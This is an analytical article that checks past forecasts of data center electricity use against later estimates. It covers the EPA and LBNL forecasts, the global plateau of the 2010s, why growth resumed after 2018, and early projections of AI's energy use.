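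News outlets also repeated overestimates of the energy used by streaming. ITIF lists nine that ran the Shift Project's figure and found only one, BigThink, that corrected its story. In 2018, several other outlets, including the BBC, had reported that YouTube views of the song "Despacito" used as much electricity in a year as five African countries. Those countries together used about 1 TWh. At that rate, all of YouTube would have needed 930 TWh a year, but its owner, Google, used 7.6 TWh.

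Andrae and Edler's projections reached more readers after a respected journal, *Nature*, cited them in a 2018 news feature. By February 2025 the feature had more than 1,000 citations and the original paper had nearly 1,500. TechCentral published *Data centres to consume 8% of world’s electricity by 2030* in 2020, after Andrae had begun cutting his estimates. A year later the trade publication DatacenterDynamics noticed people still quoting 8%, and even 20%, for data centers and communications in 2030. Its journalists thought the figures sounded too high and traced them to Andrae, who agreed that they were too high in DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*.

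## Why did data center electricity use barely grow in the 2010s?

Forecasts based on counts of machines, like those based on traffic, failed to predict the flat decade. In August 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Congress one such forecast, the *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007). LBNL researchers, including Koomey, led the team that wrote it. The team estimated that US data centers, including server closets in ordinary offices, had used 28 TWh in 2000 and 61 TWh in 2006, which is growth of 14% a year. They projected only five years ahead, the period for which they had forecasts of equipment shipments.

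The study modeled five scenarios. The results depended heavily on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, and on virtualization, which is software that lets several workloads share one server. The study put PUE at 2.0 in 2006.

| Scenario | Main assumptions for 2011 | Use in 2011 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
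| Historical trends | growth in equipment energy use continues as in 2000–2006; PUE stays at 2.0 | 124.5 |
| Current efficiency trends | one server replaces 1.08 through virtualization; 15% of new servers are efficient models; PUE 1.9 | 107.4 |
| Improved operation | operators switch on power-saving features in every suitable server, not 10% of them; PUE 1.7 | 84.0 |
| Best practice | one server replaces two; all new servers are efficient models; PUE 1.5 in most data centers | 47.7 |
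| State of the art | one server replaces five; PUE 1.4 in the largest data centers | 33.6 |

Brown and colleagues presented the last three scenarios as estimates of what was technically possible, not as predictions of what operators would do, so the second scenario is the one to compare with what happened. In that scenario, electricity use would nearly double in five years to more than 100 TWh, and peak demand would rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, which would require ten more power plants.

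Four years later, *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey 2011), a study for The New York Times, estimated that US data centers had used between 67 and 86 TWh in 2010. The EPA had projected 95.5 TWh for that year in its current-trends scenario. LBNL's next full count, published in 2016, put use at 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. That implies about 67 TWh in 2010, at the bottom of Koomey's range, and 68 TWh in 2011.

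The EPA's forecast for 2011 was 1.6 times LBNL's estimate of 68 TWh. LBNL later lowered its figure for 2014 to about 60 TWh, and if its 2011 figure is too high by the same proportion, the ratio is 1.8. The forecast implied growth of 12% a year from 2006, but actual growth was about 2% a year. That error of ten percentage points a year is no smaller than the error in some of the traffic extrapolations. The forecast total was closer mainly because the EPA started from a good estimate of current use and forecast only five years ahead.

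### Fewer servers or better ones

Koomey's study makes it possible to split the shortfall into parts, because he calculated US electricity use in 2010 under several sets of assumptions. With the number of servers that the market research firm IDC had forecast in 2007, and with power per server still rising as it had in 2000–2005, the result was 108 TWh. With the updated server count, no growth in power per server and a PUE of 1.83, it was 67 TWh. Changing one assumption at a time divides the difference of 41 TWh like this:

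- **Fewer servers:** 19 TWh
- **No growth in power per server:** 16 TWh
- **Lower PUE:** 6 TWh

(Changing them in a different order would shift the amounts a little.)

In 2011 Koomey attributed the shortfall mainly to a smaller number of servers than forecast, rather than to the efficiency improvements the EPA had described. IDC had expected the number of volume servers, the cheap machines that make up most of the stock, to grow by 56% between 2005 and 2010, but it grew by about 19%. Koomey's range was so wide because he didn't know how power per server had changed. LBNL found in 2016 that power per server had been fairly constant since 2005. If so, the smaller number of servers explains slightly less than half of the gap.

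The EPA's "improved operation" scenario gives 76.4 TWh for 2010, almost exactly the midpoint of Koomey's range. Koomey called the match a coincidence. The scenario assumed that operators would run their machines better, but they mostly saved electricity by buying fewer machines than it assumed.

Both the recession and virtualization reduced server purchases. Sales figures can't fully separate their effects, but the timing helps. Growth in the number of servers had already begun to slow by early 2007, before the financial crisis. Shipments then fell sharply in 2009, apparently because of the recession. The later server data lowered estimated growth more for the United States than for the world, which Koomey took as a sign that the crisis had hit the US market harder.

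The recession can explain a bad year or two, but not a decade of flat electricity use. Recessions mostly postpone purchases, so server sales should have recovered afterward. According to LBNL's 2016 report, however, growth in server shipments slowed from 15% a year between 2000 and 2005 to 5% between 2005 and 2010, and to only 3% after 2010. Demand for computing kept growing quickly throughout, so the obvious explanation is that operators needed fewer new servers for the same amount of work.

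LBNL estimated the effect of these improvements by modeling a scenario in which operators stopped making them in 2010. Servers stay as idle as they were, disks and network ports draw as much power, and PUE remains at 1.89. US data centers would then have used about 112 TWh in 2014, 60% more than they actually did. Chips still improve in this scenario, but LBNL assumed that computing per server and computing per kilowatt-hour would rise together and cancel out. The 60% therefore mostly measures how much better operators used and housed their machines.

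The server counts have gaps. Koomey noted that 10–30% of the servers in many data centers may be "comatose", meaning they draw power but do no useful work, and that sales-based statistics may miss some of them. IDC also left out the servers that Google built for itself. That omission was small in 2010, when Google used less than 1% of the world's data center electricity. It would have mattered more as the largest companies expanded, so LBNL's 2016 model added custom-built servers.

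### The same result worldwide

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for a worldwide plateau. Its bottom-up model combines newly available datasets on the servers, storage drives and network devices in each type of data center. It also accounts for the movement of work from small sites to large ones, which earlier extrapolations had ignored. The model's spreadsheet is public, so anyone can change an assumption and see how the estimate changes.

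Much larger changes lay behind the 6% rise in electricity use, from 194 to 205 TWh. Koomey, one of the co-authors, summarized them:

| Quantity, world | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances (separate workloads running on servers) | 6.5 times |
| Data stored | 26 times |
| Physical servers | up 30% |
| Servers per workload | down to a fifth |
| Energy intensity of servers | down to a quarter |
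| Storage energy per terabyte | down to about a tenth |
| PUE | down 25% |

Taking compute instances as the measure of service demand, the identity (energy = service demand ÷ computing efficiency × PUE) shows how much computing efficiency must have improved. Energy rose by a factor of 1.057, service demand by 6.5, and PUE changed by a factor of 0.75:

**1.057 = (6.5 ÷ 4.6) × 0.75**

Computing efficiency therefore rose 4.6-fold, or 21% a year. Together with the lower PUE, this cut the electricity used per instance by 20% a year, to about a sixth of its 2010 level. If neither had improved, the world's data centers would have used about 1,260 TWh in 2018. They would have used about 945 TWh if only PUE had improved, and 273 TWh if only computing efficiency had. So most of the saving came from the computers and how people used them, and much less from the buildings.

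The gains in the table can't be multiplied together because they overlap: faster chips are one of the reasons a single server can run more workloads. Multiplying the fivefold drop in servers per workload by the fourfold drop in the servers' energy intensity would give a twentyfold gain, but computing efficiency actually improved 4.6-fold. The saving came from needing fewer servers for the same work. The average server, with its share of storage and network equipment, used about 8% more electricity than before, since the equipment's electricity use rose by 41% (1.057 divided by 0.75) while the number of servers rose by 30%.

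An instance, like an AI task, isn't a fixed amount of work, and a typical instance in 2018 may have done more than one in 2010. The 20% annual fall is therefore in energy per instance, not energy per calculation.

Not all researchers accept that electricity use barely grew. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by a co-author of a 2022 review of 258 published estimates, says that only two research groups had credible world models, Masanet's and Ralph Hintemann's. Hintemann put the total for 2020 at 400 TWh, about twice Masanet's figure. Suppose that Masanet's group was right about 2010 and that the higher series, which gives about 320 TWh for 2018, was right about the end of the period. Electricity use would then have risen by 65%, or between 6% and 7% a year, while electricity per instance would still have fallen by about 16% a year. Even with these unfavorable numbers, energy use grew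 far more slowly than computing, but whether it hardly grew at all depends on which model one trusts. The flat US estimates can't resolve this because they come largely from the same researchers who found the global plateau.

### Where the gains came from

Each new generation of chips has smaller transistors, which need less energy to switch. Designers also replaced single fast cores with multiple slower ones. A processor's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage, so running a core at 80% of the frequency and 80% of the voltage reduces its power to about 51%. Two such cores use about the same power as one core at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work, if the software can divide the task between them. Makers of server chips were moving to this design when the EPA forecast came out, and Brown and colleagues cited estimates that it reduced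 a processor's energy use by 40–60%. The maximum power of a typical volume server stayed near 330 watts from 2007 on, so buyers got the benefit as more computing from each server.

**Idle power.** Servers in the 2000s used a lot of electricity even when idle. LBNL assumed that an idle server drew 67% of its maximum power in 2007 and 59% in 2010, and that this would fall to about 40% by 2020. Chips helped by automatically lowering their frequency and voltage when they had little to do. For a 330-watt server that is 10% busy, reducing idle power from 59% to 44% of the maximum cuts the average draw from 208 watts to 164, or 21%. LBNL had little direct evidence about how servers in use behaved, so these percentages are rough.

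**Virtualization.** Companies traditionally ran each application on its own server, partly so that one failure wouldn't affect the others. Most of those servers were 5–15% busy. Virtualization software divides a physical server into several virtual ones that act like separate machines. Suppose five servers are each 10% busy and each draw 208 watts, for a total of 1,040 watts. A single server running all five workloads would be 55% busy, including five percentage points for the virtualization software, and would draw about 270 watts. That is 74% less electricity, not counting any savings on cooling. The US Postal Service, an early adopter, found it could do without 791 of its 895 physical servers.

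The savings from virtualization and lower idle power partly overlap, because virtualization keeps servers busier and leaves less capacity idle. The same reduction in idle power saves 9% on a server that is 50% busy, compared with 21% on a less busy one.

**Storage.** A hard disk uses about the same power however much data it holds, so doubling its capacity nearly halves the energy used per terabyte. In LBNL's 2016 report, the average disk's capacity grows by about 27% a year and its power falls by 5% a year. Over eight years, these trends reduce energy per terabyte about tenfold, which agrees with the worldwide decline. But the amount of data stored grew 26-fold, so storage used about 2.6 times as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010. Total data center electricity use stayed nearly flat because storage was a small part of it.

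Large data centers use less electricity for cooling and other overhead than small server rooms do, relative to what their computers use. A small server room usually relies on an office air conditioner or a small dedicated unit, which cools the whole room and mixes the servers' hot exhaust with the cold supply. Larger sites can keep the two apart, use outside air or evaporating water when the weather allows, and buy more efficient power supplies. LBNL estimated that in 2014, for each kilowatt-hour that went to the computers, a server room used 1.23 kilowatt-hours on cooling and a hyperscale data center used 0.16. Including power losses and lighting, their total electricity use was 2.5 and 1.2 times what the computers used, a ratio known as PUE.

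**The move to hyperscale sites** combined several of the other gains. LBNL assumed that hyperscale operators kept their servers about three times as busy as other operators did and needed no dedicated spares, so one server could replace 3.75 elsewhere. By LBNL's figures for 2010 servers, 375 servers in small server rooms, each 15% busy, draw about 81 kilowatts, or 202 kilowatts with cooling and other overhead. The 100 hyperscale servers that replace them are each 45% busy and draw 26 kilowatts, or 31 with overhead. The move reduces electricity use by about 85%, even with the same model of server.

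According to LBNL, nearly all the growth in US server shipments after 2010 went to hyperscale sites. But LBNL assumed that these sites' share of servers rose linearly from zero in 2005 to 40% in 2020, because IDC's data didn't show where servers were installed.

### Gains that can happen only once

Some of these gains can continue for as long as engineers keep improving chips and disks, but others have a limit. The clearest example is PUE, which can't go below 1. Lowering PUE from 2.0 to 1.2 saves 40% of a data center's electricity. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 saves 8%, and going from 1.1 to 1 would save only 9%.

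These savings were large, but growth in demand quickly offset them. The number of compute instances grew by about 26% a year from 2010 to 2018. At that rate, the 25% reduction in PUE offset 15 months of growth. Even a drop in PUE from 2.0 to 1.0, which no real building could achieve, would offset only three years of growth.

Virtualization has a limit too, since a server can't be more than 100% busy, and operators leave some capacity free for sudden peaks. For the 2010 server in the earlier examples, raising utilization from 15% to 45% reduces energy per unit of work by 60%, which offsets four years of 26% annual growth. Raising it to 100% would offset little more than two further years. A workload can move from a server closet to a hyperscale data center only once. Idle power can't fall below zero, and reducing it saves less as servers get busier.

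Chip efficiency, the repeatable part of the gains, was improving more slowly than it once had. Koomey and the chip designer Samuel Naffziger found that the calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour at full speed doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 (54% a year) and about every 2.6 years after that (31% a year). Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies efficiency by 76 and the later one by 14. A major reason for the slowdown was that manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much each time they shrank the transistors, because more current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off.

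Supercomputer efficiency improved somewhat faster. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reported that it doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019. Supercomputers normally run close to full capacity, so they had less to gain from virtualization, and the figure mostly reflects better hardware.

Total electricity use could stay flat while progress in chips slowed because data centers had so much waste to cut. Most servers in 2010 were 10% busy, so their efficiency at full speed was a poor guide to their efficiency in practice, and the rooms that housed them were inefficient too. The savings from using idle capacity and improving those rooms offset the slower progress in chips for most of a decade.

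Masanet and colleagues calculated that the remaining efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant through one more doubling of computing demand, if companies and governments kept pursuing them. Demand growing at 26% a year doubles in three years, so from 2018 these gains would have lasted until about 2021. Masanet and Lei (2020) warned in *How much energy do data centers really use?* of a significant risk that demand, especially from AI, would begin to outpace efficiency during the coming decade, but many people who quoted the 6% figure left out this warning.

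### Did the EPA forecast prevent what it described?

A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. This may have happened to the EPA's forecast, since its purpose was to tell Congress what savings were possible, and it recommended ways to achieve them. According to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Recession's silver lining*, the forecast prompted the EPA to set up programs for data centers and their equipment under ENERGY STAR, the government's energy efficiency label.

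But the dates don't fit well enough to credit the forecast. Growth in the number of servers was already slowing by early 2007, and the forecast came out that August. Koomey dates the industry's serious interest in efficiency to early 2006, when the EPA held two public meetings with the major companies, and those meetings might deserve some credit. Since a server stays in use for about 4.4 years, even a buyer who acted on the forecast at once would still have had some older machines in 2011.

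PUE offers a better test, because the EPA team had urged operators to improve it and the recession affected it less directly. Brown and colleagues expected a PUE of 1.9 in 2011 if operators did nothing new, and 1.7 if they followed the easiest advice. LBNL later estimated that it was 1.89 in 2010, so operators had improved PUE about as much as the forecast assumed they would without doing anything new.

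The forecast was therefore mostly just wrong, at least up to 2011. Missing the financial crisis was understandable, but the current-trends scenario also allowed for far too little virtualization. It did so even though the forecast noted that IDC had already cut its projected growth in worldwide server shipments from 61% to 39% because of virtualization.

The EPA's work may have made more difference after 2011, as companies replaced old servers and buildings, but there is no good way to measure that. Operators also had strong reasons of their own to save electricity. By 2007 the power and cooling equipment for a typical small server already cost more than the server, and Brown and colleagues expected the electricity to run it would soon cost more than the server too.

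## Why did forecasts of flat demand fail after 2018?

The researchers who measured a decade of flat demand expected it to continue for a few more years. LBNL's 2016 report projected that US data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, 4% more than its estimate of 70 TWh for 2014.

LBNL used its usual bottom-up method. IDC's forecasts, made around the end of 2014, ran to 2018, and LBNL extended their average growth rate to 2020. It assumed that server shipments would rise by 3% a year and that a typical server's maximum power would stay at about 330 watts. LBNL also modeled five alternative scenarios, the lowest at about 40 TWh. In all five, it assumed that operators would save more electricity than current trends implied, and it didn't model faster growth in demand in any of them.

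Shehabi and colleagues later estimated that US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018, and that use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of the 2016 scenarios. If use had grown at a constant annual rate from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, it would have reached 106 TWh in 2020. Growth was speeding up, so the true figure for 2020 is between 76 and 106 TWh. The ratio of LBNL's 73 TWh forecast to actual use is therefore between 0.69 and 0.96.

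LBNL's forecast looks reasonably accurate because two errors partly cancelled. Its starting estimate for 2014 was about a sixth too high, judging by LBNL's later revision to 60 TWh. LBNL also expected use to grow by 0.7% a year, but it grew by about 6% a year from 2014 to 2018. The forecast underestimated annual growth by more than five percentage points, nearly as much as Andrae and Edler's expected case overestimated it over the ten years to 2025.

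### The same line for the world

The IEA's 2017 study projected that the world's data centers would use 200 TWh in 2020, barely more than its estimate for 2014. That was 90% of Malmodin's estimate of 223 TWh, a good result for a six-year forecast. Kamiya and Coroamă list the IEA's later estimates as 200 TWh for 2018, 200–250 for 2020 and 240–340 for 2022. On those figures, use grew by somewhere between 20% and 70% from 2018 to 2022. Part of the increase came from a change of method, because the IEA had begun to combine its model with Borderstep's higher estimates and operators' own reports.

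Other low projections took longer to prove wrong. In 2020 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, projected 411 TWh for 2030, but global use passed that level in about 2024. In a 2021 study, Koot and Wijnhoven of the University of Twente projected 260–360 TWh for 2025.

These outlooks were not independent, although they seemed to confirm one another. The IEA's 2017 model extended LBNL's US model, and Masanet's group updated it for their 2020 paper. The ITU took its starting point mainly from the IEA, and Koot and Wijnhoven took theirs from Masanet.

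The table scores the projections and also shows what happened to anyone who simply extended the flat line.

| Projection | Year | Projected (TWh) | Outcome (TWh) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL 2016, United States | 2018 | ~72 | 76 | 0.95 |
| LBNL 2016, United States | 2020 | 73 | 76–106 | 0.69–0.96 |
| The same, held flat | 2023 | 73 | 168 | 0.43 |
| The same, held flat | 2024 | 73 | 192 | 0.38 |
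| IEA 2017, world | 2020 | 200 | 223 | 0.90 |
| Koot and Wijnhoven, world | 2025 | 260–360 | 485 | 0.54–0.74 |
| World level of 2018, held flat | 2023 | 205 | 340 | 0.60 |
| World level of 2018, held flat | 2024 | 205 | 415 | 0.49 |
| World level of 2018, held flat | 2025 | 205 | 485 | 0.42 |

By 2025, the projection of flat global demand was too low by a factor of 2.4. Andrae and Edler's expected case was too high by a factor of 3.1. Their best case was too high by a factor of 1.3, which was closer than the flat projection.

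### What the authors claimed

LBNL did not extend its projection past 2020 because its data stopped there. The last topic the 2016 report lists for future research is what would happen after 2020. It notes that PUE, server utilization and idle power all have limits, which the industry might reach "in the not too distant future". Demand could keep growing after that. LBNL wanted more research to ensure that the success was not "simply a plateau before an increase in electricity demand resumes".

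LBNL's press release (Berkeley Lab, 2016) led with the plateau and the low growth expected through 2020. In the trade press, Data Center Frontier's *Data Center Efficiency Will Yield $60 Billion in Savings* went further, reporting that LBNL's work "soundly debunks" the idea of data centers as energy hogs.

Something similar happened to *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, the 2020 paper by Masanet and colleagues. Its authors expected efficiency to absorb only one more doubling of computing, and only with continued effort. Masanet told Quartz that this doubling would take three to five years, so even on his own timetable the claim ran out by about 2025. Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) lists what the researchers asked of policymakers:

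- stronger efficiency standards for computing equipment, with financial incentives and advice on best practice
- more research into new kinds of computing, storage and cooling
- better data collection and modeling

The titles and opening lines of articles about the paper were more reassuring than the paper itself. For example, the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* begins by rejecting the idea that more data must mean more energy use, before reporting the researchers' warning against complacency.

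Data centres' energy use worldwide rose by 50–80% between 2018 and 2023, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Either computing doubled sooner than Masanet expected or efficiency improved less than it could have. Finding out which happened would require a count of computing workloads for those years. Masanet's paper therefore can't be judged as a forecast of flat use, though many people read it as one.

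The paper called analyses "simplistic" for claiming that data centers' energy use had doubled in the past decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. It was right about the past decade, but its judgment about the next now looks wrong. Use in 2025 was already 2.4 times the 2018 level, and growth of 5% a year would bring it to three times the 2018 level by 2030.

### What changed, and when

One common explanation is that the easy energy savings ran out. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that the biggest source of savings in the 2010s was moving work out of companies' own server rooms, and that the industry has already made that move. AI labs start in hyperscale data centers, so their growth doesn't replace wasteful older equipment.

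That describes 2026 well, but it doesn't explain why growth resumed when it did, because servers were still moving to hyperscale and colocation sites at the time. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that these sites housed 20% of US servers in 2014, 57% in 2020 and 74% in 2023. Hyperscale sites alone housed 25% in 2020, whereas LBNL's 2016 projection had assumed 40%.

PUE was also still falling. Smith and colleagues estimate that the US average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and that the number of servers rose from 16.3 million to 30.9 million. These figures allow the growth to be split into parts and compared with the flat years.

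| Yearly change | World, 2010–2018 | United States, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | +3% | +11% |
| Electricity per server, with its share of storage and networks | +1% | +6% |
| PUE | −3.5% | −1% |
| Total electricity | +0.7% | +17% |

The columns cover different places, but US use was also flat for most of the earlier period. If PUE had kept falling by 3.5% a year after 2018, it would have reached 1.25 in 2024, and US data centers would have used about 165 TWh instead of 192. The slower improvement in PUE therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the increase. Most of the increase came from additional servers, and much of the rest came from servers that used more power.

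LBNL's two latest reports give rough dates for the changes in the United States:

| From | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Server shipments start to rise. They had stayed between 2.8 and 3.4 million a year since the mid-2000s, and they passed 6.5 million in 2022. |
| 2017 | AI servers with GPUs become numerous enough to matter, though they use less than 2 TWh that year. |
| 2020 | Operators keep servers longer. LBNL assumes a lifetime of 4.4 years until 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 in 2023. |
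| 2021 | GPU shipments, flat at about half a million a year or less from 2017 to 2019, begin to grow rapidly. |
| 2023 | AI servers with GPUs use more than 40 TWh. |

Longer server lifetimes also matter, though they get little attention. Operators add millions of servers a year, so keeping each one for another 1.3 years leaves several million more running, and these are the oldest and least efficient.

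OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then US data centers were probably using about twice as much electricity as in 2016. (Steady growth between LBNL's estimates for 2018 and 2023 would give 140–150 TWh in 2022, and the true figure is somewhat lower because growth was accelerating.)

AI servers were still the largest single cause of the growth up to 2023. US servers used about 30 TWh in 2014 and nearly 100 TWh in 2023. AI servers with GPUs account for roughly 40 of the additional 70 TWh. Conventional servers, whose use doubled, account for the other 30.

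But the flat forecast would have failed even without AI. The AI servers, with cooling and other overhead, used about 46 TWh in 2023. Subtracting that from LBNL's original total of 176 TWh leaves 130 TWh for data centers' other work, compared with at most 76 TWh in 2018. Energy use for that other work therefore grew by at least 11% a year.

### The companies' own figures

Shipment-based models could be wrong about the rise in demand after 2018, as they had been about the EPA's forecast period. Their results can be checked against operators' reports, which don't depend on counting servers. Kamiya and Coroamă found that the combined electricity use of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta rose from about 35 TWh in 2018 to over 110 TWh in 2023, growth of about 26% a year. These totals include offices and warehouses, and they had to estimate some missing figures. They attribute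 about 90 TWh of the 2023 total to data centers.

Customers may have closed their own server rooms when they moved to the cloud, which could have offset the fast growth at the four companies. The wider sample of 60 operators is stronger evidence that the world total grew. Their data centers' combined use doubled over the same years, and the increase of about 100 TWh is three quarters of the estimated rise in the world total. Closures elsewhere would have had to be enormous to cancel that increase, and by LBNL's figures they were not. Use by servers in US companies' own data centers fell by about 8 TWh, from roughly 18 TWh in 2014 to 10 TWh in 2023, while use by servers in other US data centers rose from about 12 TWh to 90 TWh.

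Demand grew faster after 2018, though how much faster is uncertain. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that worldwide demand grew 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2018 and 8–13% a year from 2018 to 2023.

Google's figures also support the early date. Its researchers estimated that machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, made up 10–15% of the company's energy use in the years before 2022. The company's total was growing by 20–30% a year and machine learning was growing at about the same rate, so most of the additional electricity went to other uses.

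### Beyond the order book

Bottom-up models stop being reliable about when customers' orders for new machines run out, and LBNL's 2016 projection failed at about that point. It used market data from the end of 2014, so two years of orders would have covered it through the end of 2016. US data centers did use a steady 60 TWh or so a year from 2014 through 2016, and the projection began to fail in 2017. A single case could be a coincidence, but after 2016 the model was based on little except the recent trend. Like Andrae and Edler, it was then extrapolating. It used server shipments and power per server, which are much better measures than data traffic, but it still assumed that the next few years would resemble the last few.

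The assumption about power was the furthest off. Shehabi and colleagues cite tests in which servers with eight GPUs averaged between 4.6 and 7.8 kilowatts while training AI models. LBNL's typical server of 2016 drew at most 0.33 kilowatts, so one of the new servers drew as much as 14 to 24 of the old ones at full power. Even with the right number of servers, a model that assumed the old power draw would have underestimated energy use.

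### Could anyone have foreseen it?

LBNL says in its defense that its 2016 scenarios did not capture the rise of AI, which fundamentally changed the demand for computing. This explanation is fair but incomplete. Nothing in the 2014 market data suggested that AI servers would use 40 TWh in 2023. The 2016 report mentions GPUs in its research topics, but as an example of specialized processors that might save energy.

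AI explains only part of the miss, though. US server shipments grew by about 11% a year from 2016 to 2022, more slowly than the 15% a year they had grown between 2000 and 2005. LBNL could therefore have included a high-demand scenario alongside its five low ones without predicting AI.

Growth in the world's data center energy use was also bound to pick up as the four big companies became a larger part of the total, unless their own growth slowed or others cut their use faster. In 2018 their data centers used less than 30 TWh, or about 14% of the world total. At that share, growth of 26% a year adds between three and four percentage points to world growth. By 2023 their share was 26%, and the same growth rate added almost seven points. There was also less waste left to cut. Dale Sartor, an LBNL engineer who worked on the 2016 report, told Quartz in 2020 that many hyperscale data centers were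 already about as efficient as they could be.

Forecasters in 2016 could therefore have foreseen the direction of the change, but not its date or size. That defense is weaker for people who were still quoting the plateau in 2021, when growth had been under way for four years. By then, market researchers were selling the shipment data, and most of the large operators were publishing their electricity use. Careful readers still had a reason to discount the operators' reports, because Koomey and Masanet warned that year against generalizing from the cloud companies to the whole industry. Their advice was good for the 2010s, when those companies were a small part of the total.

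The public lacked a new national estimate of data center energy use. Congress asked for one in the Energy Act of 2020, and LBNL published it in December 2024, about seven years after the plateau ended.

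## How have forecasts of AI electricity use made since 2023 fared so far?

Before LBNL published its new count for the United States, anyone who wanted a figure for AI alone had to work from Nvidia's sales. Alex de Vries, a doctoral student in Amsterdam and founder of the research company Digiconomist, used them to make one of the first worldwide estimates in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023).

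De Vries calculated how much electricity a single year's output of Nvidia's AI servers would use. Analysts expected Nvidia, which had about 95% of the market, to deliver 100,000 of these servers in 2023. The older model drew 6.5 kilowatts at full load and the newer one 10.2, so 100,000 servers running constantly at full load would use 5.7–8.9 TWh a year. By 2027 Nvidia might be shipping 1.5 million servers a year, which would use 85.4–134 TWh annually on the same assumptions.

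### A year's chips read as a total

The 85–134 TWh forecast covers only the servers made in 2027. Most servers made in the preceding years would still be running, so all AI servers together would use far more.

The IEA probably misread de Vries when it forecast in January 2024 that AI would use 90 TWh in 2026, citing him. Kamiya and Coroamă think it took his figures for 2023 and 2027 as AI's total use in those years. A straight line from the middle of his 2023 range (7.3 TWh) to the middle of his 2027 range (110 TWh) passes through 84 TWh in 2026, close to the IEA's forecast, which supports their explanation. An article in *Nature* also mistook his figures for AI's total use.

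Kamiya and Coroamă found the total by assuming that yearly output would rise in equal steps from 2023 to 2027 and adding each year's servers to those already running. They published totals for 2023 and 2027, and the totals for the years between follow from their method.

| Year | Servers made that year (TWh a year) | All AI servers in use (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.7–8.9 | 14–17 |
| 2024 | 26–40 | 40–57 |
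| 2025 | 46–71 | 85–128 |
| 2026 | 65–103 | 151–231 |
| 2027 | 85–134 | 236–365 |

The total for 2027 is almost three times the figure people usually quote, but it assumes that output grows by the same amount each year. If output grew by the same percentage each year instead, more of the servers would arrive in the later years and the total would be about 176–271 TWh.

De Vries also assumed that servers run at full load all year, which they don't, so he overestimated their electricity use. But he left out cooling and other companies' chips, which made his figure too low as an estimate for all AI.

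In 2025 he returned to the subject, now as de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, with a way to check how many chips companies had made. It starts with a bottleneck at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips:

1. Nearly all advanced accelerators need a process called CoWoS, which joins the processor to its memory. Analysts estimated that TSMC could process 126,500 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) this way in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024.
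2. Nvidia and its competitor AMD used 57% of that capacity. From the size of each product, de Vries-Gao worked out how many fit on a wafer, such as 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips.
3. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power gave 3.8 GW for the two companies. If other companies' chips draw power in proportion to the capacity they take up, the total is 6.7 GW.
4. The rest of each server adds at least 79%, which brings the range to 6.8–12 GW.
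5. At 65% of rated power and a PUE of 1.2, chips made in 2023 and 2024 would draw 5.3–9.4 GW, or 46–82 TWh over the whole of 2025.

By this count, Nvidia made about 1.6 million chips in 2023, enough for 197,000 eight-chip servers, or about twice the 100,000 that his 2023 forecast started from. In 2024 it made about 3.6 million chips, enough for 455,000 servers. If the forecast is read as a straight-line rise in annual production from 100,000 servers in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2027, it implies 450,000 for 2024, so it was almost exactly on course after a year.

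(The counts themselves are uncertain. De Vries-Gao's method gives about 4 million Nvidia and AMD chips for the whole world in 2024. The market data that LBNL uses gives 5.1 million GPUs for the United States alone, presumably because it includes cheaper chips that don't need CoWoS.)

In 2023, de Vries also described a worst case in which Google answered every search with a model like ChatGPT. Google would have needed 512,821 servers and 29.2 TWh a year, about as much electricity as Ireland uses. He thought this unlikely, mainly because the servers would cost about $100 billion and could wipe out the profit from Google's search business.

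AI needs much less energy for a given task than de Vries assumed, but companies are buying far more computing than he thought they could afford. The IEA now estimates that simple AI text queries could replace all conventional internet searches using less than 4 TWh a year. $100 billion no longer looks prohibitive, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media.

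### Scores for 2026

The year isn't over, so forecasts for 2026 can only be compared with current estimates. In June the research firm Gartner put the world's data center electricity use at 447 TWh in 2025 and 565 TWh in 2026, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). AI servers account for 31% of the 2026 figure, or about 175 TWh. Gartner appears to count cooling separately, as de Vries did. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is 485 TWh, and its projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14% a year, which gives 555 TWh for 2026. The two totals for 2026 are close, but the figure for AI servers comes from Gartner alone.

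The IEA's forecast of 90 TWh for AI was 51% of Gartner's estimate of 175 TWh. De Vries's forecast, read correctly, implies a range of 151–231 TWh, which includes Gartner's estimate.

The IEA did better on the total. In January 2024 it forecast that data centers and cryptocurrency would together use 620–1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of about 800. Without the roughly 160 TWh it expected cryptocurrency to use, the base case is 640 TWh and the range is 460–890. That base case is 1.14 times the current estimate of about 560 TWh. The estimate also falls inside the range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the top of the range is almost twice the bottom.

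The IEA's forecast started from 350 TWh in 2022, slightly above the top of the range it later adopted for that year (240–340 TWh). Its base case implied growth of 16% a year, which was about right or too slow, since its revised estimates imply 13–24%. Its total was too high even though its figure for AI was only half of Gartner's, so it overestimated the electricity other computing would use.

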